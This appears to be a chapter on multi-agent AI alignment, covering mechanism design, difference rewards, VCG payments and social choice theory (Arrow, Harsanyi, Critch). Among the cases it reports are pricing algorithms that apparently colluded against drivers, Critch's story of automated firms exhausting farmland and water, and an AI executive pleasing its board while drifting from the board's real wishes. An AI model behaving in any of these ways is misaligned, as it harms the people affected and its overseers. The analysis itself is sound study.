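In a conflict, as in the first cluster game, the agents' goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language-model agents fished a lake, grazed a pasture or managed industrial pollution. Each agent could gain by taking more, but all lost if the resource collapsed. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced prevented a collapse only 54% of the time, though newer models may do better.

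In some systems we would rather the agents did not cooperate. Many German petrol stations began using price-setting algorithms in 2017. According to research cited by Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with more than one. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. The stations' combined profit would be a terrible measure of success here, because it rises when drivers pay more. To judge a group of agents by one number, we therefore have to decide whose payoffs to include, and the people affected may have no agent in the game.

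Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that conflict with the outcome we want.

### Critch and Christiano on aligned systems

If aligning each agent well with its principal is not enough, the consequences could go well beyond traffic and petrol prices. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

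In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that do not automate fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow, and form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch then retells the story with engineering automated before management, and it ends the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome no matter which agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since different people may lead at different times and anyone who wanders off tends to rejoin.

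Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not prevent such a process. He also wants to reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He considers both kinds of intervention valuable and arguably necessary.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in the discussion that followed, asking why a company would maximise production if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate and trade, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who also need drinking water. Christiano would call a system misaligned if it knows it could do something much better for its principal but does not do it. The original story partly supports him. The companies' true objectives in it are opaque products of early training for productivity, so the story is poor evidence about what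 well-aligned systems would do.

Critch replied with a case in which alignment fails more gradually. A company's board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that the system is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all the companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch accepted that this is a bargaining failure, which is why he wants more research on bargaining between AI-run organisations.

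Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a system that follows the order to skip meetings can still be highly aligned. For Christiano, a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. On his definition, much of what Critch attributes to interaction between systems counts as a failure of individual systems.

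They also disagree about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano thinks it would lose very little. He imagines an investor who saves 95% of income while others save 99%, and estimates that the investor's share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point.) Critch thinks that small advantages could add up. He also thinks that simple goals such as production are easier to agree on than complicated human values, so the parts of each company that pursue production would cooperate better than the companies' owners do. Christiano sees no reason to expect this, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose out to one that charged for them.

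The delegation games help separate the verbal dispute from the substantive one. They show that perfectly aligned agents can produce terrible outcomes, so Critch's claim holds in principle. It remains uncertain whether agents capable enough to run companies would also have high collective capability. Sourbut and colleagues prove that a high score on the other measures does not guarantee it, but a proof that such games are possible cannot establish how likely they are. Other participants in the discussion expected well-aligned systems to warn their principals of a coming disaster and work out the necessary agreements themselves.

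That expectation may be too optimistic if the parties have private information. A seller who does not know how much a buyer will pay may ask for too much and lose a sale that both wanted. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill, so more capable AI may not prevent them.

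## The case for setting each agent's reward so that the game serves one objective

A designer who expects every agent to pursue its own payoff may still be able to choose those payoffs. On the third view, the designer judges the system by a single objective, G, and looks for rewards that lead the agents to raise it. The closest branch of economics is mechanism design, which chooses the rules and payments of a game so that its equilibria have a desired property. Jordan calls it the inverse of game theory, which starts from a game and predicts the outcome.

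The simplest such design gives each agent the full total as its reward, as in the second cluster game. Dividing the total between them is not enough. In the first cluster game, each agent was rewarded for its own jobs, so the two rewards always added up to G, but the agents still ended up at the lowest total in the table. The outcome depends on how each agent's reward changes when that agent changes its action.

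### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, considered systems too large for central control, such as constellations of communication satellites, in which every agent learns from its own reward. They looked for rewards that are aligned with G, meaning that when one agent changes its action and the others don't, its reward rises if and only if G rises.

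Their best-known solution is the difference reward, which is G minus what G would be without the agent. (They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.) Let a be the joint action, aᵢ agent i's part of it, and a₋ᵢ the actions of all the others. Agent i's reward is

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ).

Suppose agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others keep to their actions. The term G(a₋ᵢ) does not involve agent i's action, so it cancels:

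Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as G, which makes G a potential function of the game.

Suppose two drones each choose one of two sites to survey. The first site is worth 5 and the second 3. G is the total value of the sites surveyed, and a second visit to the same site adds nothing. The table gives the two difference rewards, with G in brackets.

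| | Drone 2: first site | Drone 2: second site |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone 1: first site** | 0, 0 (G = 5) | 5, 3 (G = 8) |
| **Drone 1: second site** | 3, 5 (G = 8) | 0, 0 (G = 3) |

If both drones visit the first site, G is 5 and would still be 5 if either one were removed, so each drone's reward is 0. If one moves to the second site, its reward and G both rise by 3. If each drone's reward were instead the value of the site it visits, both would stay at the first site, because 5 is more than 3.

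The proof covers only one agent moving at a time. If both drones leave the first site at once, they meet at the second and G falls from 5 to 3. Agents can also settle at an equilibrium that does not maximise G. Suppose a third site is worth 20 but takes two drones to survey. When the drones are at the first and second sites, neither gains by going to the third alone, so G stays at 8 when it could be 20. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* makes the general point that at an equilibrium of aligned rewards, no agent can raise G by changing only its own choice, but several agents changing together might.

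### Why the subtraction helps agents learn

Giving every agent G itself as its reward passes the same test of alignment. Subtracting a term from G is meant to ease the credit assignment problem, which gets worse as the number of agents grows.

The cluster game shows the effect on a small scale. When A received the total, sharing earned it 6 or 4 and hoarding earned it 4 or 2, depending on B, so a reward of 4 could follow either action. If the designer instead subtracts from A's reward the total that the cluster would have finished if A had hoarded, sharing earns A 2 whether B shares (6 − 4) or hoards (4 − 2), and hoarding always earns 0. A can then learn which action is better by trying each for one night, whatever B does.

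This version compares A's action with a default action instead of removing A altogether. The proof still works because it only requires that the subtracted term not depend on what A actually does. We can also subtract the average value of G over all the actions A might have taken.

Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on a problem with many faulty measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. The task is to pick a subset of devices whose average error is as close to zero as possible. Each device had one agent, which decided whether to include it. With 100 devices and 200 rounds, agents that received G itself had difficulty learning and did worse than a simple search that kept the best random solution so far. Agents whose reward subtracted the average did best, and with 1,000 devices they beat the search by a factor of up to 20. The choice of what to subtract matters. As the number of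 devices grew, agents whose reward compared their action with a default action improved only about as fast as agents choosing at random.

Subtraction cannot always remove the other agents' influence. Suppose agents A and B each pick a positive or negative number, and the objective G is the product. Raising A's number increases G only if B's is positive. Wolpert and Tumer use an example like this to show that a reward based on A's number alone cannot always be aligned with G.

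### Routing traffic through a network

A more practical test concerns routers, the machines that pass packets of data through a network. Many routing algorithms send each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet. Suppose router X can send a packet through A, at a cost of 5, or through B, which already carries one packet from another router. B costs 2 per packet when it carries one and 4 per packet when it carries two. X's packet would cost 4 through B and 5 through A, so the algorithm chooses B. The two packets then cost 8 in total, but they would cost 5 + 2 = 7 if X used A. The difference reward favours A because it counts the whole increase in total cost, which is 8 − 2 = 6 through B and 5 through A.

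*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) reports simulations in which the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with lowest-cost-path routing than with agents that learned from difference rewards. The lowest-cost-path routers had the advantage of knowing the recent load on every router, while the learning agents had to estimate costs from experience.

The calculation is harder when actions have later consequences. A router's choice determines which packets other routers have to carry next. If the designer removed only the router's own action and left those packets in place, the subtracted term would still depend on the choice, and the proof would fail. Wolpert and Tumer therefore also remove whatever the action affects. In practice they approximated this by removing all traffic bound for the same destination. This takes little computation because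 it requires only a record of what happened and the formula for G, without simulating how the network would have behaved otherwise. But removing more than necessary leaves more of the other agents' influence in the reward, which slows learning.

The same difficulty would arise in a team of language-model agents, where one message can change everything the others write afterwards. Deleting the message from the log would not remove its effects, because the replies to it would remain. The designer could run the team again without that agent and subtract the result, but this would require an extra run for each agent evaluated.

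### Payments that make truthful reports best

A designer who owns the agents can read their goals from their code or instructions. But when other people hold the relevant information, the designer has to ask them for it, and they may lie. Economists solved one version of this problem with payments that have the same structure as the difference reward.

Suppose several users each report how much they value every possible decision x. Let vᵢ(x) be user i's value. The mechanism chooses the decision x* with the highest total reported value and charges user i

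tᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*),

where hᵢ can be anything that depends only on the other users' reports. These are Groves payments. User i ends up with the value of the decision minus the payment:

vᵢ(x*) − tᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*) − hᵢ.

The first two terms on the right add up to G, the total value, if the others report truthfully. User i cannot change hᵢ, so it wants the mechanism to maximise its own true value plus the others' reported values. The mechanism does this if user i reports truthfully, so reporting truthfully is best for user i whatever the others report.

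*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual choice of hᵢ as the highest total the other users could have had if user i had not taken part. This choice produces the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each user's payoff is the best total with that user minus the best total without it. VCG differs from the difference reward only in that it chooses the best decision again for the remaining users instead of keeping their actions fixed.

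For a single item, this is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three research groups value one night on the cluster at 10, 7 and 4. The first group wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Its gain equals the difference between the best total value with the group included (10) and without it (7). If it had reported 6, it would have lost the night and gained nothing. If the second group had reported 12, it would have won but paid 10 for something it values at 7.

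These payments do not change the users' goals, which matters when the designer cannot choose what the participants want. They add each user's effect on everyone else to that user's payoff, much as the second cluster game did for the agents. Without payments, it is harder to prevent people from gaining by false reports, as the manipulation of votes shows.

### When the rewards have to add up

A training reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust an agent, so nobody has to fund it. The designer can therefore reward each of ten agents with the full value of the same job. If the reward is something real, such as cash or computing time, someone has to supply it, and two classic results then limit what any design can achieve.

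Holmström (1982), in "Moral Hazard in Teams", studied agents who must divide everything they produce among themselves. Suppose two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂, the output is e₁ + e₂, and each agent's effort costs it e²/2. With equal shares, agent 1 receives

(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2,

which is highest when e₁ = 1/2. The same is true of agent 2. The output is then 1, the two costs add up to 1/4, and the surplus is 0.75. If each had chosen an effort of 1, the output would have been 2, the costs 1 and the surplus 1.

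Effort is too low because each agent bears the whole cost of its extra effort but receives only half of what that effort produces. Each would choose the best effort if it received the full value of its extra output, but then the two shares would add up to 2 instead of 1. Unequal shares do worse in this example. The problem also grows with the size of the team. Ten agents with equal shares each choose an effort of 0.1, for a surplus of 0.95 instead of the possible 5.

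Holmström's remedy is to stop dividing all the output among the agents. In the example, each agent could receive 1 if the output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one agent chooses an effort of 1, the other gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by matching it and receives nothing for any lower effort. But the group has to give up its output if it misses the target, and an outsider who could keep that output would gain if the group failed. Novikov also points out a second equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. In the example, an agent whose partner does nothing would have to bear a cost of 2 to earn 1.

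If the designer can observe each agent's effort separately, it can avoid the problem by giving each agent that does its part a reward that slightly outweighs its effort, whatever the others do. This may be easier with software than with people because software agents' actions are logged, although the log does not always show how useful those actions were.

In training, the designer can reward each agent with the whole output, and each then chooses an effort of 1. But Holmström's limit applies when the rewards come from a fixed budget. For example, a platform that rewarded its agents with extra tokens from a shared allowance could not give each agent the full allowance.

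The second result concerns trade. Suppose one company has a night on the cluster that it values at 4, and another company values that night at 10, so a trade would produce a gain of 6. Under VCG payments, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10, so each gains the full 6. Both then have good reason to report their values truthfully, but an outsider has to supply the 6 that the buyer's payment doesn't cover.

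Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no cleverer set of rules avoids the problem in general. They assume that buyer and seller each know only their own value, that the two values are independent, and that each could lie anywhere in a continuous range, with the two ranges overlapping. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

- The trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and not otherwise.
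- Each side does best on average by reporting its true value if the other does so too.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

How much is lost depends on the case. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best mechanism that meets the last three conditions trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. On average, it achieves 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. So the theorem means that some worthwhile trades between agents of different companies will not happen unless somebody subsidises them or already knows the values, but it doesn't mean that such trade will usually fail.

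### Learning what to pay

VCG payments rely on participants who can report their values. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, considers a payer who has to discover what an agent wants by watching how it responds to offers. The payer might be an insurer and the agent a client. The setting is a Markov decision process in which only the agent acts, but its actions affect both. At each step, the payer offers an extra payment for each available action, and the agent then chooses. G is the sum of their two rewards, so the payments between them cancel out.

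Helou's method has two phases. In the first, the payer finds the smallest payment that makes the agent take a given action a in a given state s. If Q(s, a) is the agent's long-run value from taking that action and then doing what is best for itself, the payment is

τ(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a).

The payer does not know Q, so it offers a fixed payment over many episodes and observes how often the agent takes the action. It raises or lowers the offer accordingly, each time halving the range that could contain the smallest payment that works. If the agent loses 0.3 by taking the action, an offer of 0.5 succeeds, 0.25 fails and 0.375 succeeds.

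In the second phase, the payer uses these payments to steer the agent and learns which actions are worth paying for. Each payment just covers what the agent gives up, so the agent ends up with about what it could have earned on its own. The payer gets the rest, which has the same structure as the difference reward. It is G minus a constant, so the payer maximises G by serving its own interest.

The main theorem shows that welfare regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable G over T episodes, grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. This holds if the agent visits every state often enough and learns well enough that its own average loss from poor choices also approaches zero.

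The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, which the paper defines too weakly. The definition compares the agent with the policy that would be best for it without any payments. An agent that followed that policy and ignored every offer would satisfy the definition, but the payer could never steer it. The proof needs an agent that responds well to the payments on offer and does not temporarily refuse a sufficient payment in the hope of a better one.

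Despite the paper's title, its model has only one payer and one agent, so it does not show how to steer several agents whose actions affect one another. In the paper's even simpler simulation, an agent can reach its goal quickly and pollute, or take a detour that reduces pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour led the agent to pollute less and raised total welfare. The simulation illustrates the value of payments but does not test the two-phase method.

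### Users who mislead their own agents

Most of these designs assume that an agent knows what its user wants, but a user may do better by giving the agent false information when it has rivals. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) studied users whose learning agents play a game repeatedly on their behalf. Each user tells its agent about its goals, such as a cost or a value, and the agents then learn to play the game defined by those reports. They found that users generally have an incentive to misreport to their own agents, and that the outcome can differ greatly from what a standard analysis predicts.

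An invented example shows how a user can gain by misreporting to its own agent. Two companies each use an agent to decide how much of a product to sell. The price is 15 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 3 to make. If both companies report their costs truthfully, the agents reach an equilibrium in which each company sells 4 units at a price of 7 and earns 16. Suppose the first company instead tells its agent that production costs nothing. Its agent raises its quantity to 6, the rival's agent responds by cutting its own to 3, and the price falls to 6. The first company earns 6 × (6 − 3) = 18, which is 2 more than if it had reported truthfully, while its rival's earnings fall to 9.

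The lie works because it commits the agent to selling more, and the rival's agent responds by selling less. If each company chooses its most profitable report given the other's, both claim a cost of 0.6 and each earns only 11.52. Customers benefit from the lower price, so whether the lying is bad overall depends on whether G counts that benefit.

Learning agents can also remove the incentive to report truthfully that a well-designed auction provides. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) shows that users can gain by misreporting their values to their agents in repeated second-price auctions, the single-item case of VCG. An agent that always loses earns nothing from any bid below the winning one, so it has no reason to learn to bid its user's full value. The winner may then pay less than it would against a truthful bidder, so a user can gain by exaggerating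 their value in order to win. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the paper finds that users do best by reporting truthfully to their agents. The usual advice to people who bid for themselves is the opposite, to bid their true value in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones.

### Jordan's objection

Jordan's demand that designers respect people's goals is partly a response to this line of research. He mentions a book edited by Tumer and Wolpert as an example of work on artificial collectives with designed utilities, and distinguishes his approach from it. Wanting privacy or a fair wage is not a fault in a person's reward function for an engineer to correct.

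The reply is that the difference reward is meant for machines. Wolpert and Tumer write that a designer controls the whole "psychology" of an artificial agent, and so does not need auctions or other devices to make the agent honest. But when they list road traffic as an application, they note that the agents are human, with relatively inflexible preferences. A designer can accept everything Jordan says about people and still set the rewards of the routers or drones that serve them. People's goals then belong in G, and if people have to reveal those goals or change their behaviour, the designer can use payments that leave the goals as they are.

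This reply is convincing when one owner controls all the machines, but weaker when each agent works for a different person, because setting an agent's reward then changes whose interests it serves. An aligned reward guarantees that an agent's gain does not lower G, but it does not protect any particular user. Suppose the two drones belong to different companies, each of which profits from any site it surveys, even if the other has surveyed it too. Under the difference reward, one drone moves from the first site to the second. G rises by 3, but that drone's owner now gets 3 instead of 5 and would do better to restore the old instructions.

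The designer could pay that company slightly more than 2 to accept the move, which would be worthwhile because G rises by 3. But the designer may not know what the first site is worth to the company, and the company would then have a reason to exaggerate its loss. VCG payments would remove that incentive, but they might cost more than the designer can afford.

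## Can the goals of several people be combined into one function?

The difference reward and the VCG payments both assume a total, G. When the agents have several principals, someone has to construct G from what those principals want, and so far the method has been to add up their numbers. Even if everyone reports honestly and the operator of a shared cluster only wants a measure for judging outcomes, it is still unclear whether any measure can fairly reflect what all the principals want, or whether it would have to be a sum.

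The two best-known results on this question reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what people can report. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable method of combining preferences exists, and John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a weighted sum is the only acceptable method.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Three research groups have to choose one overnight schedule for their cluster. The table gives the number of jobs each group would finish.

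| | Schedule X | Schedule Y | Schedule Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **Group 2** | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Group 3** | 2 | 0 | 5 |

If the groups vote on two schedules at a time, X beats Y with the votes of groups 1 and 3, Y beats Z with those of groups 1 and 2, and Z beats X with those of groups 2 and 3. Whichever schedule they pick, a majority would prefer another. Each group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no function can score the three schedules in a way that matches all three votes. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

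Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule would do better. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
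- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall comparison of X and Y depends only on how each person compares X with Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the overall ones.

If there are at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Most practical voting rules break the independence condition. Under the Borda count, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite of three options, 1 to the next and none to the last. Suppose three voters rank X first, Y next and Z last, while two voters rank Y first, X next and Z last. X gets 8 points and Y gets 7. If the two voters now move Z above X, X drops to 6 points and Y wins. The overall ranking of X and Y has reversed, even though no voter has changed how they rank X against Y.

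Arrow's rules use only rankings, and Group 1 ranks X above Y whether the difference is one job or a thousand. Arrow deliberately excluded the strength of preferences because he thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another.

If we do accept the numbers in the table as comparable, the impossibility disappears. The totals are 7 for X, 9 for Y and 6 for Z, which rank the options without a cycle. Addition also meets the other conditions once we restate them for numbers, since the comparison of X and Y depends only on the numbers people give to X and Y. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to inputs of this kind and showed that the impossibility remains if we can measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths across people.

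A designer can sometimes avoid the problem without comparable numbers. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as sizes of a shared budget, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. Majority voting then produces no cycles, and with an odd number of voters it picks the median ideal. This approach gives up the unrestricted domain condition, because the designer has to know that preferences take this form.

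### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered preferences over lotteries as well as certain outcomes. He assumed that each person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, discussed earlier with the reward hypothesis, and so maximises the expected value of some utility function. He assumed that the overall judge also maximises expected utility and respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the judge, and if everyone prefers one, the judge prefers it too. The judge's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

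The proof is short. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the people's utility functions and W the judge's.

1. Two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility leave everyone indifferent, and therefore the judge as well. So the judge's value depends only on the list of expected utilities, and we can write W = f(u₁, …, uₙ).
2. Take two plans with utility lists x and y. A fair coin toss between them gives each person the average of two utilities, so its list is (x + y)/2. The judge maximises expected utility, so the toss is worth the average of f(x) and f(y). Hence f((x + y)/2) = (f(x) + f(y))/2, and the same holds for a biased coin.
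3. A function that respects averages in this way must be linear, so W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ plus a constant. Because the judge follows unanimous preferences, we can choose weights that are not negative.

A judge who multiplies utilities, as in the earlier example of the research and sales departments, can choose a plan that everyone likes less than the alternative. Suppose a safe plan gives two users, Ana and Ben, a utility of 1 each, while a coin toss gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Each expects 2 from the toss and so prefers it. But the product of their utilities is 1 under the safe plan and 0 however the coin lands, so the judge picks the safe plan.

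Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose the judge must choose one of three plans for Ana and Ben. Ana's plan gives them utilities of (1, 0), Ben's gives (0, 1) and a compromise gives (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights of 0.5, the plans score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the judge chooses the compromise. With weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, they score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, so the judge chooses Ana's plan. The compromise wins only if Ana's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. The judge satisfies Harsanyi's conditions with any of these weights.

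Equal weights are not neutral either, because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we doubled all of Ana's numbers, her choices between lotteries would stay the same, but the plans would give (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 0.6), and equal weights would pick Ana's plan. A designer who wants two people to count equally therefore has to decide first how their scales compare. The designer could set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, but then someone who cares little about the options has as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on them.

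In 1953, Harsanyi derived equal weights by imagining an observer with the same chance of being each member of society. This observer has to compare being Ana under one plan with being Ben under another, so the argument needs the comparison between people that the 1955 theorem leaves open. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make a similar point about engineers, who rarely think they are choosing weights. A developer who trains a model for the highest average accuracy has in effect decided that a correct prediction is worth the same to every user.

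### Fairness and the meaning of the numbers

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum ignores how people come to get what they get. If Ana and Ben both want one indivisible machine, giving it to Ana (1, 0) and giving it to Ben (0, 1) score the same with equal weights, and so does tossing a coin between them. Most people would say that tossing a coin is fairer than handing the machine to Ana. The objection also applies when there is no tie. If Ana would gain 1 and Ben 0.99, maximising the sum gives the machine to Ana every night.

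Diamond concluded that the judge need not satisfy the independence axiom, even if the axiom is reasonable for an individual. One reply is to count the unfairness as part of the outcome. If Ben resents never having had a chance, or suffers an injustice whether he resents it or not, then being passed over without a lottery is worse for him than losing one, and his utility should reflect this. The theorem then still applies, but someone has to decide how much the unfairness should lower his utility.

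Another reply is that a judge who prefers tossing the coin would have to toss it again after it lands in Ana's favour, since the choice is again between giving her the machine and tossing. That follows only if the judge forgets the first toss, because a judge who keeps a record of it can reasonably say that Ben has had his chance.

Some people want the sum to include a separate term for equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay on what goals to give a powerful AI, warns that intuitions about distributing good things may not carry over to distributing utility. If a group that has had no computing time benefits more from an extra hour than a group that has had ten hours, a plain sum already favours sharing the hours out. But this reply doesn't help Ben, because the machine is worth slightly less to him than to Ana every night.

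Sen questioned whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare at all, since they represent how a person chooses between risks. Suppose Ana and Ben each get welfare x from x jobs, but both are cautious and choose between lotteries to maximise the expected value of √x. Finishing 9 jobs for Ana and none for Ben produces total welfare of 9, while finishing 4 for each produces 8. Yet Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is higher for the even split, because √4 + √4 = 4 and √9 + √0 = 3. On this reading, the theorem describes the form of a consistent judge's utility function and gives no reason to maximise total welfare.

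Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend Harsanyi by starting with a judge who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. If this judge also meets Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries, total welfare and Harsanyi's sum of risk utilities must rank riskless outcomes in the same way. If the outcomes are varied enough, this requires each person's risk utility to be a straight-line function of their welfare. So in the example with square roots, nobody can both maximise total welfare and respect unanimous choices between lotteries. This is a good answer to someone who accepts total welfare as the standard for riskless outcomes, but it gives Sen no reason to accept that standard.

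Sen's objection is probably less damaging for someone designing a yardstick than for moral philosophy. The designer can use the weighted sum as a consistent way of respecting what people choose, without claiming that it measures how well their lives go. However, the designer cannot defend equal weights by pointing to equal welfare.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds. In practice, people who share a system also disagree about what will happen, which makes their unanimous support for an option a weaker reason to choose it. Qu, an economist, recalls an example in which two people agree to a duel because each expects to win. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −2, and each puts their own chance of winning at 85%, each expects to gain 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. But one will win and the other will lose, so their payoffs always add up to −1, and no single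 set of odds on who wins would give both an expected gain.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a judge need not respect agreement of this kind, because the parties agree for incompatible reasons. He had proved in 1995 that when people differ in both their forecasts and their utility functions, a judge with one of each generally cannot respect all their unanimous preferences without adopting one person's outlook. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility results in this area to the same cause, which is that disagreements about values and about facts can cancel out. Some economists have therefore proposed respecting unanimity only when everybody would gain under some single forecast, a condition the duel does not meet.

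One can also keep unanimity and give up the single forecast. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who build one machine to act for both of them, and who know about each other's beliefs but still disagree. They want a policy that is Pareto-efficient when each of them judges it by their own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy must, after observations o, choose the action that maximises

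w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂ | o].

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i assigned in advance to the machine's observations o, given its actions so far, and Eᵢ[uᵢ | o] is person i's expected utility by their own beliefs. The machine therefore uses Ana's beliefs to evaluate Ana's interests and Ben's beliefs to evaluate Ben's. It also multiplies each person's weight by Pᵢ(o), which gives more influence to people who predicted its observations better.

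Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9, and Ben gives it 0.1. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 once we rescale them to add up to 1. If the machine then chooses among the three plans from before, Ana's scores 0.9, Ben's 0.1 and the compromise 0.6, so it picks Ana's. If it stays dry, the machine picks Ben's.

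Both people approve of this in advance, because each is 90% sure of getting 1 and so expects 0.9, while the compromise would give 0.6. In effect, they have made a bet that the machine will settle. Critch gives a similar example in which a robot divides a cake, and shows that no fixed pair of weights produces a policy as good for both people. When the two people have the same beliefs, their weights never shift, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

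After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the weights before rescaling are 0.81 and 0.01, so Ana holds nearly 99% of the influence. She gained it by forecasting the weather well, which has nothing to do with how much her interests matter.

Critch's policy is also the kind of agreement that Mongin distrusts. An outside judge with their own forecast who weighted the two people equally would see that the bet always produces a total utility of 1, while the compromise produces 1.2. Whether the result is attractive depends on what the function is for. It makes sense as an instruction for a machine that two parties must agree to build, because they would reject anything that looks worse to both of them. Critch is concerned that countries unable to agree might build rival systems instead. A regulator who wants to measure what happened afterwards has much less reason to let the weights depend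 on the weather.

Critch lists several limits of the theorem. Efficiency alone is a weak requirement, since a machine that ignores Ben completely is also efficient. The theorem doesn't ensure that each party does better than it would without an agreement. And if the weights depend on people's stated beliefs and goals, people may have reason to misstate both.

### A committee with vetoes

People who cannot agree on weights might prefer to use none and instead let each person veto any change to the status quo. However, this arrangement would be unstable if a system without a single utility function were bound to waste resources.

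John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argued that a group can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. His example is a committee that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, because some member would veto each swap. Nobody can exploit the committee by charging it for a series of swaps that ends where it began, because its preferences contain no circle. Yet it has no utility function in the ordinary sense. It refuses both swaps but is not indifferent between the pizzas, since it would still refuse if the new pizza came with a small bonus that didn't satisfy the objecting member.

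Wentworth showed that a committee of this sort can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. He also thought financial markets work this way, because traders accept only trades that leave them no worse off, and the distribution of wealth among them affects what the market as a whole does.

He changed his mind four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. Suppose he and Lorell share one pizza and have the following preferences about it.

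| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **David** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **John** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes they never swap, and the average score is 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If both give up these vetoes in advance, they always swap, so they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David's average then rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

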